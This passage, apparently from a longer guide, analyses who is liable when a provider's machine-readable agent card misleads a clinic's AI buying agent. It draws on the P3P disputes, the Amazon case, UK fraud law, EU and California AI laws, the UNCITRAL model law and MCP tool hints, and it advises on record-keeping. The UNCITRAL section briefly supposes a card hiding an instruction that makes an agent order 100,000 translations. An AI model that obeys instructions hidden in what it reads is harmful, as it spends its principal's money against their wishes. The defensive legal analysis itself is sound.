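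Providers could also pay a guarantor to back their bonds, as building contractors do, instead of locking up their own money. The guarantor would have to investigate each provider, but many buyers could then rely on its findings. The guarantor would also have to recover its losses from any provider that lied, or the bond would no longer deter false disclosures.

These measures can reduce the disadvantage for newcomers but not remove it, because buyers who trust every new seller also trust cheats who have just changed names. The cheapest way to reduce suspicion of honest newcomers may be to link each account to a registered company with named owners, so that victims of fraud know whom to sue. An honest firm does this once, at little cost, while a cheat has to find a new company and new owners after every fraud.

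## Who is liable when a disclosure misleads an agent

A buyer that knows which company is behind a service knows whom to sue, but not whether it would win. Suppose service A's card says "keeps no data", and the clinic's agent buys the translations because of this. Six months later, the 1,000 letters leak from a server where A's model supplier had kept them, and the clinic loses $10,000. The clinic could try to recover the money from A, the registry that listed A, an auditor who vouched for A, or the company that made the buying agent, but it may have to bear the loss itself.

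The law of misrepresentation developed around statements that one person makes to another, and nobody at the clinic read A's card. A's lawyer could argue at the outset that text passing between two programs is a technical setting and not a statement to anyone.

### The P3P disclaimer

Lawyers and engineers had this argument in 2001 about P3P compact policies, the codes that websites sent to Internet Explorer to describe their privacy practices. Benjamin Wright, a lawyer in Dallas, feared that companies would become legally liable just by sending the codes that got their cookies accepted. He proposed adding another code, DSA, to the end of each policy. P3P didn't define DSA, but a site would explain elsewhere that the code disavowed any liability for the others. Under the P3P specification, an unrecognised code leaves a policy's meaning unchanged, so Wright expected the browser to ignore DSA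 and accept the cookie.

Lorrie Cranor, who chaired the group that wrote the specification, rejected the idea in an exchange on W3C's mailing list (Cranor, 2001). She wrote that a code that cancels the rest of a policy is a "mandatory extension", and that a site that needs one may not use a compact policy at all. Wright replied that this penalized honest administrators, because one who needed an extra term to describe her practices accurately couldn't send a compact policy, and the browser would then block her cookies. Cranor answered that by default the browser blocked only third-party cookies for lacking a compact policy, but that still left the problem for sites that set such cookies.

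Wright then promoted "dummy" codes on his own website, where he also sold a 30-page guide for $49.95. In January 2002, Cranor (2002) answered in more detail that unknown codes don't change a policy's meaning, so a site that sends one is still making a statement about its practices, even if it "crosses its fingers behind its back". She added that many people expected the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, to treat the disclaimer as deceptive.

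Cranor had the better argument. Wright's plan worked only if the browser ignored the disclaimer, so the site would benefit from the statement while hiding the disclaimer from the browser, its only reader. Google's disclaimer, "This is not a P3P policy!", had the same weakness a decade later.

Regulators from several countries also held in 2002 that P3P policies were legally binding. They said a policy "constitutes a representation to consumers" on which consumers can rely (quoted by Leon and colleagues). But no court had ruled on the point, and the regulators didn't follow it up. By September 2010, the FTC had acted against companies over deceptive ordinary privacy policies, but never over a machine-readable one.

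P3P had codes for what a site would do if it broke its policy. In the 2010 sample, 54% of compact policies included a promise to correct errors, but fewer than 1% included MON, the code for a promise of compensation.

### The case against Amazon

A US court could have settled the question in 2011, when a group of internet users sued Amazon. They alleged that Amazon had deliberately published a "gibberish" compact policy to trick Internet Explorer into accepting its cookies. They also complained about a second kind of cookie that the browser's filter didn't recognise.

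Judge Robert Lasnik dismissed the whole complaint that November but let the users try again. According to the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*, the users had not shown any plausible harm. The federal computer-fraud law required a loss of at least $5,000, and none of the users said their computer had slowed down. The judge also doubted that Amazon had deceived anyone, because its privacy notice told visitors that it used cookies to collect information about them. The users admitted they hadn't read the notice, but he thought it probably applied to them anyway.

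The court in the Amazon privacy case never decided whether the code itself was a statement. *The Cookie Crumbles for Amazon Privacy Plaintiffs* (Balasubramani, 2011), a lawyer's commentary on the ruling, notes that the court did not ask whether tricking a browser amounts to misleading its user, or whether code addressed to a machine can contain a promise.

A second ruling in June 2012 ended the computer-fraud claim for good but left open a claim under Washington State's Consumer Protection Act. Balasubramani's *Plaintiffs Squeak Past Motion to Dismiss in Amazon P3P Case* points out that Amazon's notice told users they could control cookies through their browser settings, which seems to help the users' argument. In September the judge refused to make Amazon hand over its documents about the P3P code because the remaining dispute concerned the notice written for people (US District Court for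 the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Protective Order*). The parties settled in November 2012 on undisclosed terms (Inside Privacy's *Amazon Settles Flash Cookie Lawsuit*).

The clinic is in a better position in one respect because it paid for a service and can show a $10,000 loss. But A could use Amazon's other defence. If A's terms of service include the sentence "our suppliers may retain text for up to 30 days", a court might give that more weight than the "keeps no data" in the card, even though the agent read only the card. The agent needs to also fetch the terms and stop if they conflict with the card. The contract should also specify which document prevails.

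### False statements to machines in UK law

In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, a false statement made only to a machine can be criminal fraud. Under section 2 of the *Fraud Act 2006*, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation in order to gain something or cause someone else a loss. Section 2(5) adds that a representation may count as made even if it goes only to a system that handles communications, "with or without human intervention".

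The *Fraud Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* give typing a number into a chip-and-PIN machine as an example of making a representation to a machine. Parliament worded the rule on such representations broadly because it would be artificial to treat a lie differently only because it was told to "a machine or a piece of software" and no one else. A buying agent's software fits that description well. The notes also include posting a representation on a website, which is roughly how a provider publishes an agent card.

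The offence protects businesses as well as consumers, and the prosecution doesn't have to show that anyone lost money. A statement counts as false if it is wrong or misleading and the person making it knows that it is or might be. A provider that suspected its supplier was keeping copies, but wrote "keeps no data" anyway, could therefore be guilty.

However, the prosecution must also prove dishonesty, so the offence doesn't cover a provider that was only careless. The notes describe a two-stage test of dishonesty, but English courts have since dropped the second stage, which asked whether defendants realised that other people would think them dishonest. Section 2(5) also applies only to this offence. A court hearing the clinic's claim for compensation might find the reasoning behind it persuasive, but the Act doesn't require the court to follow it.

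### Other laws and whom they protect

Most of the newer laws on AI would help the clinic less than their names suggest.

| Law | Status | Whom it helps | Does it cover A's false claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US FTC Act, section 5 | In force | Mainly consumers, sometimes small businesses | Possibly, but only the FTC can bring the case |
| UK Fraud Act 2006, section 2 | In force | Anyone, including businesses | Yes, if A was dishonest |
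| EU AI Act, Article 25(4) | Adopted in 2024 | Makers of high-risk AI systems | Only if the clinic builds such a system and A supplies part of it |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 | Individuals | No, if the only harm is a privacy breach |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The public | No |
| California AB 316 | In force since January 2026 | Anyone suing over harm from AI | Only by removing one defence |
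| UNCITRAL model law | Recommended to countries in 2024 | Both sides of a contract | No, it leaves this to other laws |

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce", and the FTC has used it against false claims about AI. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, a test had found 53% accuracy on general text. Workado wrote that claim for people, so the case doesn't settle what happens when only software reads a claim. A private buyer can't sue under section 5 and would have to sue under a state law. Washington's, for example, requires the plaintiff to prove an injury to "business or property", which a clinic could do.

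Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk AI system to have a written agreement with its component suppliers. The agreement must specify the information and technical help the maker needs to comply with the Act. Free and open-source components are mostly exempt. This rule comes closest to requiring risk disclosures between businesses, but a clinic that just buys translations probably falls outside it. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed postponing them in November 2025, so the date may have changed.

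The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, including software that runs on the provider's own servers. If a mistranslated dose injured a patient, the patient could claim compensation without proving anyone was careless. The clinic couldn't claim for its own financial loss, though, and according to the directive's preamble, a privacy infringement doesn't by itself trigger liability.

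California's SB 53 bans any "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" (Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*), but it applies only to frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful models. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and a leak of 1,000 letters falls far short of that.

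The law also exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The maximum penalty is $1 million. It applies only to large frontier developers (Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025)), and the state's Attorney General enforces it (Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025)). SB 53 might still help a clinic indirectly, by making a large developer more careful about statements that a small translation company repeats.

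AB 316 prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a California court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It creates no new liability, and defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it.

### When an agent's purchase counts as the principal's

The model law from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL, 2025) is the text that deals most directly with contracts made by software. It has no legal force in a country until that country enacts it. A commission note from May 2026 lists it among the UN's texts on electronic commerce (UNCITRAL, 2026).

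Under Article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose. The clinic therefore couldn't avoid paying A by saying that its agent had placed the order. An unexpected result alone doesn't change this.

Under an exception in Article 8, which is optional for countries, a provider can't rely on an agent's action if the buyer couldn't reasonably have expected it and the provider knew, or should have known, that the buyer didn't expect it. If A's card hid an instruction that made the agent order 100,000 translations instead of 1,000, the clinic would have a strong case under this article. Its case over the false claim "keeps no data" would be weak, because the agent bought the service that looked best, as the clinic expected.

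Article 9 leaves the consequences of false disclosures to each country's other laws. Under Article 10, using an automated system doesn't excuse anyone from those laws, so A couldn't avoid them by saying that a language model wrote its card.

Article 6 is more useful for drafting a contract. Under it, a court cannot reject a contract just because its terms are in computer code or incorporate information from a source that changes, so a machine-readable disclosure can be part of a contract. But if the contract refers only to "the provider's current agent card", A could change its promise by editing the card, so the contract should identify a specific version.

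### What calling a field a "hint" does

MCP calls every tool annotation a hint and tells clients not to base decisions about using a tool on hints from untrusted servers. A provider whose annotation was false would cite this warning in court and could argue that the buyer had no right to rely on the annotation.

How well this works depends on the kind of claim:

- **Careless misstatement.** The label helps the provider a lot, because the buyer usually has to show that relying on the statement was reasonable.
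- **Deliberate fraud.** The label helps much less. Courts are reluctant to let a liar argue that the victim should have been more suspicious, and the UK offence doesn't require anyone to have believed the lie.
- **Breach of contract.** The label hardly matters if the contract repeats the claim as a promise. The buyer then has to prove that the provider broke the promise and what that cost, but not that the provider knew the claim was false.

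Calling a field a "hint" also doesn't make a false statement in it true. As with Wright's DSA code, the provider wants buyers to act on the field and would deny responsibility only afterwards. But the provider's position is stronger here, because Wright's disclaimer worked by going unnoticed, while MCP's warning is in the published standard, where every developer of a buying agent can read it.

The standard's warning covers only the annotations. Answers to the clinic's questionnaire aren't hints unless someone labels them as hints, so the questionnaire should state that the clinic will rely on the answers and that they form part of the contract. This is the legal counterpart of the rule that a field should be a contract if it is valuable only when true.

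### Responsibility for one false claim

The table assumes that A also had an auditor.

| Party | Duty | Likely defence | Evidence the clinic needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Not to mislead buyers, and to keep its contractual promises | It believed the claim, or its terms said something else | The card and terms at the time of purchase, and proof that someone kept the letters |
| Registry | To do what it promised, and to respond to known problems | It only passed on the provider's text | The listing, any "verified" badge and earlier complaints |
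| Auditor | To take care in its work for its client, and sometimes for buyers it knew would rely on it | The report covered another system or period, or wasn't meant for this buyer | The full report, and a letter allowing the clinic to rely on it |
| Maker of the buying agent | To supply software that works as described | The clinic chose the settings, or no software could have detected the lie | The software version, settings, test results and known faults |
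| Principal | To protect its patients' data, and to pay for what its agent bought | It took reasonable precautions | Its own record of the decision |

**The provider**, A, is the obvious party to sue. Its best defence is probably ignorance, since its supplier kept the letters. In England, that defence may fail even if A was honest. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, a seller whose false statement led to a contract has to pay damages unless it proves that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. A provider that never asked its supplier would struggle to prove this. Under EU data-protection law, a company that processes personal data for a client is also fully liable to that client if its subcontractor breaches the subcontractor's own data-protection duties.

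Blaming its software would not help A either. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about a refund. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

The bigger problem for the clinic may be getting the money. Many standard contracts limit the provider's liability to the price paid, which here is $20. These limits don't usually apply to fraud, but the clinic would have to prove it, and a lawsuit could easily cost more than the $10,000 the clinic lost. For small purchases, a bond or insurance is more useful than the right to sue.

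US law largely protects a registry, like other websites, from liability for what other people post on it. EU law protects it as a host until it knows that the content is illegal, and after that only if it acts quickly. A registry loses most of this protection for its own statements. If it gave A a "privacy verified" badge without checking anything, the clinic could complain about the badge itself.

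**The auditor.** An auditor usually limits who may rely on its report. SOC 2 reports, for instance, are meant for a restricted group of readers. If the clinic finds A's badge online and never asks for the report, it will probably have no claim against the auditor. Before a large purchase, the clinic should ask the auditor to confirm in writing that it may rely on the report.

**The maker of the buying agent** is in the position browser makers were in with P3P, because its software interprets other people's statements. According to the minutes of W3C's *Future of P3P Workshop* (2002), Cranor complained that some programs described policies inaccurately and that their makers had no incentive to correct the mistakes, even after others had pointed them out. Participants also noted that programmers were making value judgements about what to block, and that most users would keep the default settings.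 They discussed guidelines and certification as remedies.

The agent's maker can hardly be at fault if the agent believed a plausible lie. It could be at fault if the agent read a blank entry as "keeps nothing" or ignored the clinic's rule that every retention claim needs evidence. The clinic would need to show that the fault changed the outcome, for example by rerunning the purchase with the rule applied.

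**The principal**, here the clinic, remains responsible to its patients whatever the other parties owe it. In the EU, it may use only companies that give sufficient guarantees about data protection, and it must have a written contract that covers deletion. US health-privacy law also requires a written agreement with a company that handles patient records for a clinic. An agent that relies on a card to send real letters to an unknown company could therefore cause the clinic to break the law, even if the card is accurate.

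The agent can still compare the offers, but for this job a person should approve the contract before any letters leave the clinic.

### Agreeing in advance how to settle a dispute

When each side's software has acted on its own reading of a disclosure, both principals may sincerely believe that their agent behaved correctly. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework that the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, propose deciding several things beforehand:

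1. The agreement defines the terms that the agents will use, because two organisations can attach different meanings to the same field. For the clinic, the scope of the retention field already settles what "keeps" means.
2. It states whose reading is authoritative if the parties disagree, and names an arbitrator.
3. It sets the standard of evidence.
4. It gives the parties a period in which to cancel high-value commitments.
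5. A person approves any high-value or irreversible step.

A right to cancel protects money much better than it protects data. Reid and colleagues point out that once an agent has transferred data to another organisation, its own organisation can't reverse the transfer on its own. A 14-day right to cancel would get the clinic's $20 back but not its letters. The clinic should therefore have its agent accept the offer and a person review the contract, and have the software send the letters only after the cancellation period ends.

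The proposals suit organisations that have already accepted a common set of rules, such as the members of a marketplace. No authority can impose such rules on the open internet. Arbitration is also too slow for agents that can make thousands of purchases a day, and nobody will appoint an arbitrator over a one-cent payment. The clinic's job is large enough to justify a short contract, and the agent can drop A if A refuses to sign one.

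### The record a buying agent should keep

Every claim in the table of parties depends on showing what A's card contained on the day of the purchase. A can change the card at any time, and the official MCP registry keeps no copy of a tool's definitions. Reid and colleagues note that each organisation normally has its own logs, which aren't linked to anyone else's.

P3P's designers had seen the same gap. In W3C's *XML signed policy specification* (2003), Giles Hogben warned that a company could too easily disown its policy, because users had little means of proving what had been on its server at a given time. He proposed that sites sign their policies so that users could produce them as evidence, and that users be able to set their software to require a signature.

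A buying agent's software can save most of what the clinic would need automatically.

| What to record | Example for the purchase from A | What it helps to prove |
|---|---|---|
| The disclosure as the agent read it | The full card and questionnaire answers, with A's signature if there is one | What A claimed |
| The terms written for people | A copy of the terms of service and the contract | Whether the terms contradicted the card |
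| Hash and time | A hash of each document, and when the agent fetched it | That nobody has altered the copies since |
| The alternatives | The offers from B and C, with prices | That the clinic would have chosen another service if A had told the truth |
| The rule applied | "Drop any service that keeps letters for more than a day; then choose the lowest expected cost" | That the retention claim affected the choice |
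| The checks made | Signature valid; no audit offered; 300 trial letters clean | That the clinic took reasonable care |
| The software | Versions of the agent and its language model, with all settings | Whether the maker's software was at fault |
| Approval and transfer | Who approved the purchase, and a hash of the letters sent | Who was responsible, and which letters A received |

The alternatives and the rule are easy to leave out of the record, but they may decide the case. To recover its loss, the clinic normally has to show that the false claim led it to buy from A. It can do this easily if the record shows that the software would have rejected A for any answer longer than a day. If the record contains only a language model's explanation of its choice, A's lawyer can argue that the model would have chosen A anyway. A fixed rule also lets an outside expert rerun the decision with the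 true retention period.

A hash that the clinic stores on its own computer proves little to a sceptical judge, because the clinic could have invented the card and then computed the hash. A's signature on the card solves this. If A doesn't sign, the clinic can send the hash to an independent timestamping service at the time of purchase, which at least shows that the clinic didn't write the card after the dispute began. The clinic can also email A a copy of the card and ask for confirmation before sending any letters.

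The record should contain no patient letters, because they could leak from it too. The clinic should keep the record for as long as it could sue or be sued, which is six years for an ordinary breach of contract in England.
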